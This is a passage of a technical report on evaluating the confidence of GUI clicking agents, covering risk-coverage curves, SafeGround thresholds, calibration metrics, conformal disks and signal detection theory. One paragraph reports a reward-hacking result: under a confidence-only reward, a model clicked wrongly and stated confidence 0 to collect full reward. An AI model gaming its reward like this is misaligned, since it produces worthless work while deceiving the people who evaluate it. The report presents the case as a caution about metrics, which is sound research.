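| AURC of the agent's confidence | 0.058 | 0.323 |
| AURC of a perfect ranking | 0.031 | 0.262 |
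| Excess AURC (the difference) | 0.027 | 0.062 |
| Average AURC of a random ranking | 0.200 | 0.600 |

A random ranking in the familiar application has a lower, and so better, AURC (0.200) than a perfect ranking in the novel one (0.262). Someone who compared two agents by AURC alone could easily prefer the more accurate one even if its confidence scores were uninformative. That may be the right choice for getting work done, but AURC alone doesn't show which agent knows its limits.

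Excess AURC is AURC minus the score of a perfect ranking, so it leaves out the errors that no ranking could avoid and measures those caused by misordered clicks. In the familiar application, wrong click 7 ranks above correct clicks 8 and 9, which makes two misordered pairs. In the novel application, wrong clicks 4, 5 and 6 rank above correct click 7, which makes three misordered pairs. These also come earlier in the ranking, where errors add more to AURC.

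The excess still depends on accuracy, though, because a bad ranking can increase it more when errors are common. A random ranking has an average excess of 0.169 in the familiar application and 0.338 in the novel one. The agent's excess is 16% of the random figure in the first and 18% in the second, so its ranking is only slightly worse in the novel application, even though its excess there is more than twice as large.

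### How much a confident mistake counts

AURC also weights errors oddly. With ten clicks ranked by confidence, moving a single wrong click from tenth place to ninth adds 0.011. Moving it from second place to first adds 0.1, about nine times as much, because the selective risk at 10% coverage is then 1 of 1. The area therefore depends heavily on the few top-ranked clicks, which also vary most from sample to sample.

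Traub, Bungert and colleagues criticise AURC on these grounds in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) and propose replacing it with AUGRC, the area under a "generalised" curve. At each coverage level, this curve shows the wrong clicks carried out divided by all clicks, including those held back. Moving a wrong click up one place in the list of ten then always adds 0.01 to AUGRC.

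On the twenty clicks, AUGRC is 0.05 for the familiar application and 0.24 for the novel one. A perfect ranking would get 0.03 and 0.21. The excess is therefore 0.02 and 0.03, which is just the number of misordered pairs, two and three, divided by 100. For large samples, with accuracy a, the measure splits cleanly:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,a\,(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

Better ranking could remove the first term, and the second depends only on accuracy. AUGRC still mixes the two, but an evaluator can separate them. However, AUGRC is harder to explain to a user, who wants to know the selective risk, meaning how often the agent is wrong when it acts.

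### Accuracy curves and rejection ratios

Papers on clicking agents often plot accuracy instead of error among the clicks carried out, and report the area under that curve (AUARC), for which higher is better. When both areas use the same coverage levels, AUARC is 1 minus AURC, so it has the same problem. In *SafeGround*, the combined uncertainty score has an AUROC of 0.802 for UI-TARS-1.5-7B and 0.753 for Holo1.5-7B, another open grounding model. But UI-TARS has the lower AUARC, at 0.648 against 0.671 for Holo. The score ranks UI-TARS's clicks better, but UI-TARS gets only 41.6% of its clicks right, against 52.4% for Holo.

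One remedy is to compare AUARC with the value a perfect ranking would reach. *How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?* reports that its place-weighted score, PACE, reaches 87–91% of this ceiling for its three main agents. These percentages make PACE look closer to perfect than it is, because even a random ranking scores well when most clicks are right. In the familiar application of the running example, a random ranking would reach 83% of the ceiling.

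Kumar and colleagues instead use a rejection ratio, which measures how much of the gap between random and perfect rejection a score closes as the agent holds back on up to half of its clicks. A ratio of 0 is no better than random, and 1 is perfect. They warn that the ratio depends on accuracy and is easiest to interpret between settings with similar accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B on UI-Vision and POINTS-GUI-G-8B on OSWorld-G have almost the same best AUROC (0.816 and 0.820), but their ratios are 0.877 and 0.568.

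The reason is probably the cut-off at half. The Qwen model gets only 15.2% of its UI-Vision clicks right. When right clicks are that rare, the ratio only requires keeping them out of the bottom half, which nearly any sensible score will do. POINTS gets 65.9% of its OSWorld-G clicks right, so its score has to identify the wrong third almost exactly to match a perfect ranking.

### What real curves look like

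A few points on the curve are often more useful than its area. The table gives selective risk for three open agents on ScreenSpot-Pro, calculated from the accuracies that *How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?* reports for PACE.

| Agent | 5% coverage | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoCUA-8B | 2.3% | 2.3% | 6.8% | 19.0% |
| UGround-V1-7B | 8.1% | 17.9% | 28.5% | 53.3% |
| UI-TARS-7B-DPO | 59.5% | 44.6% | 36.5% | 50.2% |

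The first two agents behave as one would hope, but UI-TARS-7B-DPO doesn't. Its surest 5% of clicks were wrong more often than not, whereas the next 15% were right about 71% of the time. Setting a very strict threshold would therefore have raised this agent's error rate. Its AUROC of 0.785 looks respectable because AUROC averages over the whole ranking, so errors among the few most confident clicks barely affect it.

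EvoCUA's reported selective risk of 19% at half coverage is impossible on the full ScreenSpot-Pro dataset. The same paper gives it an accuracy of 35.2% there, so even a perfect ranking would have a selective risk of about 30% at half coverage. The percentages fit a subset of roughly 880 of the 1,581 items, probably the clicks whose two coordinates each had exactly three digits, which the method requires. If so, half coverage of the subset is only about 28% of all items, and a working agent would still need another rule for clicks outside the subset.

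Coverage also doesn't show how many of the withheld actions would have been correct. On ScreenSpot-V2, withholding the least certain 10% of EvoCUA's clicks prevented 36.7% of its errors. If about 9% of its clicks there were wrong, as in the full set, then about two-thirds of the withheld clicks would have been right.

### From samples to a threshold: SafeGround

A curve shows what would have happened on clicks that already have labels. A user needs a threshold for clicks that nobody has labelled yet, and preferably some assurance about the error rate. *SafeGround* describes one complete way to get there:

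1. The model answers each request ten times with random sampling, which gives ten clicks. One of the ten, picked at random, becomes the click to carry out.
2. The method divides the screenshot into patches 14 pixels wide and counts the clicks in each. It ignores any patch that holds no more than 30% as many clicks as the fullest one, and joins neighbouring patches into regions.
3. It scores each region by the average share of clicks per patch, and computes an uncertainty score from how these region scores are spread.
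4. On a calibration set of labelled clicks, it finds the highest uncertainty at which the error rate is still provably acceptable.
5. In use, the agent carries out clicks below that threshold and passes the others to a stronger model or a person.

The uncertainty score combines how close the second-best region's score is to the best one's (weight 0.2), the entropy of the region scores (0.2), and the chance that two draws from those scores would pick different regions (0.6).

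Suppose six of the ten clicks land in one patch on "Save", three in one patch on "Save as" and one somewhere else. The patch with the single click falls below the cut-off, and the remaining regions score 0.6 and 0.3, or two thirds and one third after rescaling. The first quantity is 1 − (0.6 − 0.3)/0.6 = 0.5, the entropy is 0.92 of its maximum, and the third quantity is 1 − (4/9 + 1/9) = 0.44. The combined score is 0.55. If all ten clicks had landed in the same patch, the score would be about 0.02.

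The score depends on the model giving varied answers, so a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times looks certain. For Holo1.5-3B, the score's AUROC was 0.806 at the standard sampling temperature of 1.0 and 0.682 at 0.3, where answers are less random.

### The bound on wrong clicks

Suppose the user will accept an error rate of at most α among the clicks carried out. It isn't enough for the error rate on the calibration clicks to be below α, because a small sample can look good by luck. If n calibration clicks pass a threshold and X of them are wrong, the method instead calculates the highest true error rate that could plausibly have produced so few errors:

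$$\text{upper bound} = \sup\{R : \Pr(\text{Bin}(n, R) \le X) \ge \delta\}$$

Bin(n, R) is the number of errors in n independent clicks that are each wrong with probability R. When δ is 0.05, the bound is at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time. The method then picks the loosest threshold whose bound is at most α.

The agent's six most confident clicks in the familiar application were all correct, but with so few clicks the upper bound on the error rate is still 39%. To bring that bound below 5%, an evaluator needs at least 59 accepted calibration clicks with no errors.

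The guarantee has two weak points. One is that it assumes calibration and test clicks are exchangeable, meaning roughly that they come from the same source and their order doesn't matter. Random halves of one benchmark satisfy this automatically, but clicks in a new application may not. With α at 45%, calibrating on the familiar clicks would give a threshold of 0.60, at which 56% of the clicks carried out in the novel application are wrong.

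The other weak point is the search for the threshold. The paper's proof covers one threshold fixed in advance, but the algorithm tries every candidate and keeps the loosest that passes, so it has more chances to accept one by luck. In the familiar application with α at 45%, for example, the bound passes at six clicks (39%), fails at seven (52%) and eight (47%), and passes again at nine (43%), so the algorithm would accept nine. A more careful procedure would test thresholds in an order fixed beforehand and stop at the first failure. Here it would have to start at six clicks, because five or fewer can't pass even without an error, and it would settle on six after failing at seven.

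In practice the slip may be small. Over 100 random splits of ScreenSpot-Pro, the average test error stayed below the chosen limit for every model *SafeGround* plots. But the guarantee is about how often a single split exceeds the limit, so counting those splits would have tested it more directly.

### How it did on ScreenSpot-Pro

The experiments used about a fifth of ScreenSpot-Pro for calibration and passed uncertain clicks to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which got 53.3% right on its own. The table shows the whole system's accuracy, in per cent, for three limits on the error rate.

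| Model | Alone | Limit 0.34 | Limit 0.42 | Limit 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holo1.5-7B | 52.4 | 58.7 | 55.7 | 52.4 |
| Holo1.5-3B | 45.5 | 53.4 | 52.0 | 47.4 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 41.6 | 53.7 | 53.0 | 47.9 |
| GUI-Actor-2.5VL-7B | 45.7 | 55.2 | 53.6 | 49.2 |
| GUI-Actor-2VL-7B | 40.8 | 55.2 | 54.0 | 50.7 |
| GTA1-7B | 46.9 | not attainable | not attainable | 50.0 |

The best result, 58.7%, is 5.4 percentage points better than Gemini alone. A small model and a large one that are each right about half the time fail on partly different clicks, and the uncertainty score is good enough to exploit this. The paper's claim of consistent improvement over Gemini is too strong, because only 11 of the 27 attainable combinations of model and limit beat Gemini across all five limits in the paper. Some of the wins are tiny, such as 53.4% for Holo1.5-3B, which amounts to about two more correct clicks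 in a test set of 1,265.

The lowest limit in the table is 0.34, so the strictest setting allows up to about a third of the clicks carried out to be wrong. For GTA1-7B, the method could not meet even a limit of 0.42. It reports this before anyone uses the agent, which is better than accepting a limit and then exceeding it.

The promise applies only to the clicks that the small model carries out, not to the ones it passes on. With Holo1.5-7B and a limit of 0.34, the system as a whole was still wrong 41% of the time, because Gemini also missed many of the difficult clicks it received.

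Kumar and colleagues found a similar floor with a related technique that controls the average error rate. With a limit of 20%, only the best confidence scores, mostly classifiers on hidden states, gave a usable threshold on ScreenSpot-Pro. Every score gave one on ScreenSpot-V2, but their four open models miss at most 12% of the targets there, so these models would meet the limit without holding back.

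### A less favourable comparison

The guarantee holds even if the score is poor, but the method will then hold back more often or find no acceptable threshold. The guarantee therefore doesn't show that clicks scattered over the screen are a good enough signal, and the evidence on that is mixed.

In its own tests, *SafeGround* compares its combined score with the average token probability of the answer, for the four models that provide token probabilities. The combined score had the higher AUROC for all four, by 0.02 to 0.05. Its AUARC was slightly lower for GTA1-7B (0.551 against 0.552) and only 0.002 higher for Holo1.5-7B.

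*How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?* tests the same combined score on EvoCUA-8B, MAI-UI-8B and UGround-V1-7B. The combined score had AUROCs of 0.704, 0.683 and 0.802, lower than those of average token probability (0.764, 0.723 and 0.816). PACE had a higher AUROC than both, and it also had the higher AUARC for every agent.

These comparisons score different clicks, which probably matters. In the second, every score applies to the model's most probable click, whereas in *SafeGround* the click carried out is one of the ten random samples. If six samples hit the target and four scatter, a randomly chosen sample has a 40% chance of missing, so the scatter measures the risk almost directly. The most probable click may still be right, in which case the scatter raises a false alarm. An evaluator should compute the score for the kind of click the agent will make, and most agents would have little reason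 to pick one of their ten answers at random.

### Unequal errors and unfinished work

Ordinary selective risk counts every wrong click as 1, regardless of its consequences. Suppose that in the familiar application, wrong click 7 hit empty space and wrong click 10 sent an unfinished email. Swapping these two outcomes would not change the curve. But before the swap, the agent could avoid sending the email by holding back on click 10 alone, while after it, the agent would have to hold back on clicks 7 to 10.

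The definition allows for this, because the loss ℓ can be any penalty. In their field, Abdaljalil and colleagues penalise wrongly supporting a claim more than wrongly refuting one, and they don't penalise declining to answer. A system that never answers would therefore have the lowest loss, so they minimise risk only for a given level of coverage.

For a computer-use agent, it is more natural to measure holding back by the time it takes the user. Suppose the user spends one minute on each click the agent leaves to them and two minutes undoing each wrong click. In the familiar application, the user loses the least time, three minutes, when the agent carries out nine clicks. If undoing an error takes five minutes, the best number is six clicks, and the user loses four minutes. In the novel application, the best number is three clicks in both cases, and the user loses seven minutes. The curve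 provides the counts, but the user also needs these time estimates to choose a point on it.

Errors also differ in how much harm they do, so a single confidence threshold for every click is crude. If harm is measured in time, an agent should go ahead when the probability of an error times the time needed to repair it is less than the time needed to ask. If asking takes a minute, the agent needs at least 80% confidence when an error would take five minutes to repair, and 99% when it would take a hundred. None of the scores in the running example reaches 99%. The rule also works only if clicks scored at 80% are correct 80% of the time. The risk–coverage curve can't show whether they are, because, like AUROC, it uses only the order of the scores. For actions that nobody can undo, such as payments or deleting files, Kumar and colleagues advise against approving clicks automatically at any confidence.

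An evaluator who doesn't know how much harm each error does can still check whether a score catches the worst ones. Scatter has an advantage on this check. In an earlier part of their data, Kumar and colleagues found that one of the *SafeGround* scores was best at ranking misses by distance in four of five settings, though other scores detect misses better.

The coverage lost by holding back is harder to determine when the clicks belong to one task. In ScreenSpot-Pro every item is a separate screenshot, so skipping one has no effect on the others. In real work, the agent can't skip the click that opens a dialog and then carry out the clicks inside it. If click 10, the least certain of the ten, had to come first in a task, holding back on it would block the other nine, and coverage would be zero instead of 90%.

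Where the agent stops matters as much as how often it stops. If an agent changing a flight holds back before its first click, the user only has to answer a question. If it holds back after cancelling the old booking but before making the new one, the user may be left without a seat. The risk–coverage curve counts both as one click not carried out. An agent with good judgment would ask before cancelling if it expected to be unsure about the booking page, but to measure that, an evaluator would need the agent's confidence in steps it hasn't reached yet.

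## Whether stated probabilities match success rates (calibration)

An agent that acts whenever it is at least 80% sure relies on that 80% meaning something. Confidence scores are *calibrated* if they match success rates. Of all the clicks with a confidence of 0.8, 80% are right, of all those with 0.6, 60% are right, and so on. If y is 1 for a right click and 0 for a wrong one, the condition is:

$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid c = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

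If a question takes one minute and a repair takes five, as before, the agent should act without asking when its stated probability is 0.80 or higher. In the familiar application, this rule takes four minutes of the user's time. In the novel application, the agent carries out six clicks without asking and gets three wrong. The repairs take fifteen minutes and the questions take four, for a total of nineteen, while asking about every click would have taken ten. The agent ranked its clicks equally well in both applications (AUROC 0.875), so the extra time comes entirely from its stated probabilities, which were too high in the novel application.

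### Reliability diagrams and ECE

Few clicks share exactly the same confidence score, so evaluators can't measure a success rate for each score. Instead, they group clicks with similar confidence and compare each group's mean confidence with its success rate. A *reliability diagram* plots the result, with confidence on the horizontal axis, success rate on the vertical axis and one bar per group. If the agent is calibrated, the tops of the bars lie on the diagonal. Bars that end below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and bars that end above it indicate underconfidence.

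Splitting the twenty clicks at 0.80 gives two bars per application:

| Group | Clicks in each application | Mean confidence | Success rate, familiar | Success rate, novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and above | 6 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Below 0.80 | 4 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

In the familiar application, the agent's stated probabilities were slightly too low for the clicks it was most confident about and slightly too high for the others. In the novel application, they were far too high for both groups.

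Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average gap between success rate and mean confidence, weighted by the number of clicks in each group B:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

For the familiar application, this is 0.6 × 0.117 + 0.4 × 0.15, or 0.13. For the novel one, it is 0.6 × 0.383 + 0.4 × 0.40, or 0.39. The result depends on the grouping, though, sometimes heavily:

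| Grouping | ECE, familiar | ECE, novel |
|---|---|---|
| All ten clicks together | 0.01 | 0.39 |
| Two groups, split at 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| Bands 0.1 wide | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| Every click alone | 0.27 | 0.49 |

When all clicks are put in a single group, the agent's calibration in the familiar application looks almost perfect, because its underconfidence on clicks it is sure of cancels its overconfidence on doubtful ones. In the novel application, the agent errs in the same direction on both kinds of click, so splitting them into two groups doesn't change the measured calibration error.

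Very small groups cause the opposite problem. Suppose a click with a perfectly calibrated confidence of 0.8 is alone in its group. It has an 80% chance of being right, which gives a gap of 0.2, and a 20% chance of being wrong, which gives a gap of 0.8, so the average gap is 0.32. ECE therefore tends to rise as groups shrink, even for a perfectly calibrated agent. Two ECE figures are comparable only if they use the same grouping and similar numbers of clicks, so readers need to know a paper's grouping to interpret its ECE.

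ECE also doesn't measure how well an agent's confidence scores separate correct clicks from wrong ones. Agent B from the start of the report, which gave every click a score of 0.8, has an ECE of exactly 0, while Agent A, whose scores identify every error, has a worse ECE of 0.14.

### The Brier score

The Brier score doesn't use groups. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and what happened, and lower is better:

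$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

It puts agents A and B in the sensible order, with 0.026 for A and 0.16 for B.

The reason to square the difference is that squaring rewards honesty. If a click has a true chance p of being right and the agent states c, the expected score is:

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

If a click succeeds with probability p and the agent states probability q, the expected squared error is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The agent can't change the second term, which reflects how unpredictable the click is, so it does best by stating p, which makes the first term zero. If the score used the absolute difference instead of the squared one, an agent that was 60% sure would do best by claiming 100%.

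On the twenty clicks, the agent's Brier score is 0.121 in the familiar application and 0.337 in the novel one. An agent that always stated its own success rate would score 0.16 and 0.24, so the agent's confidence is better than this baseline in the familiar application and clearly worse in the novel one. The baseline has a slight advantage, since an agent in new software doesn't know its success rate. But an agent that said 0.5 every time, which takes no knowledge, would score 0.25 and still do better than the agent in the novel application.

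### How overconfident clicking agents are

*How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?* compares two open agents' accuracy with their mean token probability, averaged over the whole reply:

| Agent | Dataset | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-UI-8B | ScreenSpot-V2 | 0.952 | 0.945 | +0.007 |
| MAI-UI-8B | ScreenSpot-Pro | 0.939 | 0.494 | +0.445 |
| EvoCUA-8B | ScreenSpot-V2 | 0.875 | 0.910 | −0.035 |
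| EvoCUA-8B | ScreenSpot-Pro | 0.833 | 0.352 | +0.481 |

MAI-UI-8B's average confidence is only about one percentage point lower on the harder dataset than on ScreenSpot-V2, while its accuracy is 45 points lower. Its confidence stays near 0.95 whatever the screenshot, which happens to be about right on easy ones. The close match on ScreenSpot-V2 therefore looks more like coincidence than self-knowledge, and testing only on consumer software would make the model seem very well calibrated. Each gap between confidence and accuracy is also computed over a whole dataset, so the small gap on ScreenSpot-V2 could hide overconfidence on some screenshots that cancels underconfidence on others.

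According to the paper, averaging over the whole reply can hide uncertainty in the few digits that decide where the click lands. PACE avoids this problem but isn't a probability either. Its values for the two Stata clicks, −0.35 and −1.90, need converting before they give a chance of success.

Asking the model directly for its confidence gives no better calibration. On ScreenSpot-Pro, *Enhancing Trustworthy GUI Grounding via Self-Critiqued Reinforcement Learning* reports an ECE of 0.589 for UI-TARS-7B, 0.481 for UI-TARS-1.5 and 0.631 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. An agent that claimed 100% confidence for every click would have an ECE equal to its error rate. For UI-TARS-7B, which gets 35.7% of these clicks right, that would be 0.643, close to its actual 0.589.

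### Correcting the numbers afterwards

If an agent's 0.9 usually means 0.5, an evaluator can translate it. This is called recalibration, and a common method is isotonic regression, which assumes only that a higher score should never mean a lower chance of success:

1. Collect labelled clicks with their confidence scores and sort them from least to most confident.
2. Write 1 next to each right click and 0 next to each wrong one.
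3. Wherever a value is higher than the one after it, merge the two and give both their average. Keep merging until the values never fall.
4. Give each new click the value that belongs to its confidence score.

From click 10 up to click 1, the familiar application gives 0, 1, 1, 0 and then six 1s. The 0 from click 7 comes after two 1s, so these three merge into 0.67. The novel application gives three 0s, a 1, three 0s and three 1s, and there the fourth to seventh values merge into 0.25. The two translations look like this:

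| Agent's confidence | Translation fitted to the familiar application | Translation fitted to the novel application |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 and 0.70 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| 0.80 to 0.88 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 1 | 1 |

A confidence of 0.85 means certain success in one application and a 25% chance in the other, so the labelled clicks have to come from the software where the agent will work. Using the familiar application's translation of confidence into probability on the novel clicks worsens their Brier score from 0.337 to 0.40. The novel application's own translation lowers the score to 0.075, but that figure is optimistic because the same clicks were used to produce and test the translation.

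The zeros and ones in the table also show that a method this flexible can overfit when it has only ten clicks to learn from. Six successes in a row don't make a seventh certain. With only a few dozen labels, a smooth curve with two parameters would probably work better, although it requires assuming the curve's shape.

Recalibration can't help the agent tell which clicks are wrong. A correction that always rises with confidence keeps every pair of clicks in the same order, so AUROC stays the same. Isotonic regression also has flat stretches, where clicks that had different scores become ties. These ties can raise or lower AUROC, by a little or a lot. The familiar translation gives clicks 1 to 6 a value of 1, which cuts AUROC on the novel clicks from 0.875 to 0.65. But isotonic regression can never move a right click above a wrong one that had a higher score. If a score carries no information,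 the ideal correction only produces another agent B.

Kumar and colleagues measure ECE after isotonic regression, fitted on the calibration part of each dataset. Their figures therefore show how well each score can be turned into a probability using labels from the same dataset, not how far to trust a model's stated confidence. Even after this correction, ECE on OSWorld-G was above 0.40 for some scores based on hidden states, the family that ranked errors best overall. These high ECEs aren't evidence that good ranking comes at the expense of calibration, because the best-ranking score in the family never had an ECE above 0.40 in the 80 combinations of score, model and dataset that Kumar and colleagues checked.

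An ECE that high after correction is strange, because correction should bring even an uninformative score close to the overall success rate. Kumar and colleagues blame extreme values and small calibration sets. Another possible cause is that the scores are fitted to the calibration clicks, of which OSWorld-G has only about 110. If the correction is fitted to the same clicks, where the score performs unrealistically well, it will be inaccurate on new ones. An evaluator can avoid this by fitting the score on one set of labelled clicks and the correction on another.

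### Training the agent to state better numbers

*Enhancing Trustworthy GUI Grounding via Self-Critiqued Reinforcement Learning* tries to fix the numbers at the source. Its method, HyperClick, retrains Qwen2.5-VL models to output a click and a confidence together. For each training item the model produces eight answers, each answer earns a reward, and training makes the above-average answers more likely. An answer earns one point for the right format, one for landing in the target box, and up to one more for a confidence ĉ close to a target value C:

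$$R_{\text{confidence}} = 1 - (\hat{c} - C)^2$$

C is 0 for any click outside the box. Inside, it is 1 at the centre and falls off in a bell curve, with a standard deviation of a quarter of the box's width horizontally and a quarter of its height vertically. On the "Save" button from earlier, 80 pixels wide and 20 high, the target is 0.61 for a click 5 pixels below the centre and 0.20 for one 9 pixels below.

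Both of those clicks are right. A model that learned the target perfectly would report a confidence of 0.20 for a click that was certain to succeed, so the target can't be a probability of success, and the paper says it isn't meant as one. The paper's stated aim is confidence that ranks clicks and helps decide when to hold back.

The main result is nonetheless an ECE. HyperClick-7B reached 0.249 on ScreenSpot-Pro, against 0.481 to 0.631 for the three comparison models. That is a large improvement, but it still leaves an average gap of 25 percentage points between stated probability and success rate. The ECE of a very overconfident model is also easy to reduce by lowering all its probabilities. HyperClick-7B gets 48.2% of these clicks right, so if it gave a probability of 0.48 for every click, its ECE would be almost 0. An AUROC would have shown whether training helped the model distinguish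 its correct clicks from its wrong ones, but the paper doesn't report one. It also doesn't show how the three other models would have done after recalibration, which needs labels but no retraining.

HyperClick's confidence is also somewhat noisy. When the researchers fixed a click and had the 7B model state its confidence eight times with random sampling, the mean variance was 0.019. They call this stable, but it corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.14, enough for a click's stated confidence to drop from 0.85 to below 0.75 by chance.

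The researchers also tried a simpler target that was 1 for any click inside the box and 0 for any click outside it. The reward is one minus the click's Brier score, so the model does best by stating its true chance of success. This version reached 92.7% accuracy on ScreenSpot-V2, compared with 93.7% for the bell curve, so they chose the bell curve. They did not report which version was better calibrated. The simpler target looks like the better starting point for someone who needs probabilities.

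In one of their experiments, the confidence reward was the only reward, and accuracy fell to 2.1%. The model had learned to get the full reward by clicking in the wrong place and reporting a confidence of 0. Its ECE and Brier score would have been close to perfect, so good calibration scores do not show that a model is accurate.

### Regions in place of probabilities

Instead of a probability that the click is right, an evaluator can ask for a region that probably contains the target. Kumar and colleagues test this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns past errors into a margin with a guarantee. In its simplest form it draws a disk around each click:

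1. For each labelled calibration click, measure the distance in pixels from the click to the centre of the target.
2. Sort the distances, and pick the one that the desired share of them does not exceed.
3. Use that distance as the radius of the disk around every new click.

Suppose nine calibration clicks landed 2, 4, 5, 7, 9, 12, 15, 18 and 700 pixels from the centres of their targets. If a new click comes from the same source, its distance is equally likely to fall in any of the ten places in the combined ranking. A disk around the new click with a radius equal to the eighth distance, 18 pixels, therefore has at least an 80% chance of containing the target's centre. A 90% guarantee requires the ninth distance, which increases the radius to 700 pixels.

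Researchers usually call this promised share "coverage", but "containment rate" is a better name here because it avoids confusion with the share of clicks the agent carries out. The disk does not determine whether the agent clicks. *SafeGround* provides a different guarantee, which limits the error rate among the clicks carried out.

The jump from 18 to 700 explains most of what Kumar and colleagues found. When the goal was a disk that contains the target 90% of the time, their open models needed radii of 132 to 269 pixels on ScreenSpot-V2 and 833 to 1,547 on ScreenSpot-Pro. The models miss few targets on ScreenSpot-V2 but many on ScreenSpot-Pro, where the disk has to be large enough to cover most of the misses as well. A disk with a radius of 1,000 pixels, centered on a 3,840 × 2,160 screen, covers more than a third of it. Such a disk accurately reflects how little is known about the target's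 location, but it will usually contain dozens of other controls.

Small disks could be quite useful because a supervising program could look up the controls inside the disk and ask the user only if one of them does something irreversible. That works if the disk holds "Save" and "Save as", but a disk with a radius of 800 pixels will nearly always contain a control that does something irreversible, so the program will ask nearly every time.

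A fixed radius is also wasteful because every click gets the same size disk, however confident the agent was. Kumar and colleagues scale the radius by a confidence score, so that less certain clicks get larger disks. This cut the radius from 743 to 481 pixels for POINTS-GUI-G-8B on OSWorld-G, and from 1,469 to 1,076 for UI-TARS-1.5-7B on ScreenSpot-Pro. They estimate that a well-calibrated score could reduce the radius by 40 to 60%, but the reductions in the four examples they highlight are 20 to 35%. Scores based on hidden states gave the biggest reductions. For the open models, coverage stayed within one percentage point of the 90% target with both fixed and scaled disks.

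With Gemini 3.1 Pro on ScreenSpot-Pro, the fixed disks fell short:

| Promised containment | Actual containment |
|---|---|
| 95% | 92.6% |
| 90% | 88.4% |
| 80% | 79.5% |

Kumar and colleagues suspect that the calibration and test clicks differed in some way connected to the commercial interface. This seems unlikely, because random splits should spread any such difference evenly over both parts. Part of the shortfall may come from their formula, which takes the plain 95th percentile of the calibration distances. That value is slightly too low when there are few distances. With 60 calibration clicks (a fifth of the 300-example subset they used for Gemini on ScreenSpot-V2), the plain method would choose the 57th, 54th and 48th distances for targets of 95%, 90% and 80%. On average, regions drawn at these distances would contain the target element 93.4%, 88.5% and 78.7% of the time, which is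 close to the results in the table. If that is the cause, using the next distance up would fix most of the shortfall.

The guarantee is also only an average over all clicks. An agent's disks can contain the target 99% of the time in a text editor and 60% in a drawing program and still meet a 90% guarantee overall. Like recalibration, the method also depends on new clicks coming from the same source as the calibration clicks. Suppose an evaluator sets the radius at 18 pixels in the familiar application, where eight clicks in ten are right and the right ones land that close to the centre. In the novel application, where only four in ten are right, a disk of the same size will contain the target about 40% of the time, and its size will not show the drop.

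## Separating self-knowledge from raw accuracy

AUROC, AURC and ECE all depend on which errors an agent makes. This makes scores hard to compare between agents, because a stronger agent makes fewer errors and different ones. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) points out that each model's right and wrong answers form their own classification problem, so the AUROCs of two models are measured on different problems.

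A less accurate agent can have a higher AUROC. In the familiar application, the agent got clicks 7 and 10 wrong, and its AUROC was 0.875. Suppose a weaker agent gave the same ten scores but also got clicks 8 and 9 wrong. Its accuracy would be 0.6 instead of 0.8, but its AUROC would be 1, because all four wrong clicks would have lower scores than all six right ones.

*What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) considers an artificial model that games AUROC in much this way, and argues that real models rarely do. Across 523 image classifiers, the rank correlation between AUROC and accuracy was 0.03, and the model with the highest AUROC had the fourth-highest accuracy. So AUROC doesn't systematically favour weak models, at least in image classification. But accuracy can still distort a comparison between two models. As a clicking agent improves,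 it may stop making wild misses before it stops making near misses, which are harder for a score such as PACE to detect. Its AUROC could then fall even though its monitoring is no worse.

Agent B got a perfect ECE of 0 even though it gave every click the same confidence. The Brier score ranked agent A above agent B, but it can also be misleading when an agent is highly accurate. An agent that is right 98% of the time and always reports 0.98 confidence has a Brier score of 0.020, better than agent A's 0.026, even though its confidence scores can't be used to identify any of its mistakes and agent A's can be used to identify all of agent A's.

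### Signal detection theory and the two-choice task

Psychologists faced this problem long before computer-use agents existed, and they addressed it with signal detection theory, which starts from a task with two possible answers. Suppose an evaluator shows a model 200 screenshots of a mail program, 100 with an active "Send" button and 100 with a greyed-out one, and asks each time whether the button is active.

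The theory assumes that each screenshot gives the model some amount of internal evidence that the button is active. This evidence varies in a bell curve, with the same spread for both kinds of screenshot but a higher average for the active ones. The model answers "active" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold, the criterion. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is d′ ("d-prime"):

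$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

Sensitivity, d′, is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate). The hit rate is the share of active buttons that the model labels active, the false-alarm rate is the share of greyed-out buttons that it labels active, and z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A model that labels 84% of active buttons and 16% of greyed-out ones as active has a d′ of about 2, as does a model that labels 93% and 31% as active. The second model has a lower criterion, meaning it labels buttons active more readily. On a test with equal numbers of active and greyed-out buttons, it is slightly less accurate (81% against 84%) but distinguishes them about equally well.

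In the same theory, a model should be more confident in its answer the further its evidence is from the criterion. If the model uses its evidence perfectly in this way, d′ determines how well its confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones. The table gives the AUROC the theory predicts for a model with no bias towards either answer.

| d′ | Accuracy | AUROC with ideal confidence |
|---|---|---|
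| 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

All four models monitor themselves as well as possible, but their AUROCs range from chance to 0.90. The first model can't do better than chance because it is guessing. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, note that its right answers are lucky guesses, so nothing in its evidence could distinguish them from its wrong ones.

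### Meta-d′ and the M-ratio

In 2012, Maniscalco and Lau turned this relation round. From the confidence ratings, they work out the d′ that an ideal observer would have needed to produce them, and call it meta-d′. Because it has the same units as d′, an evaluator can divide one by the other:

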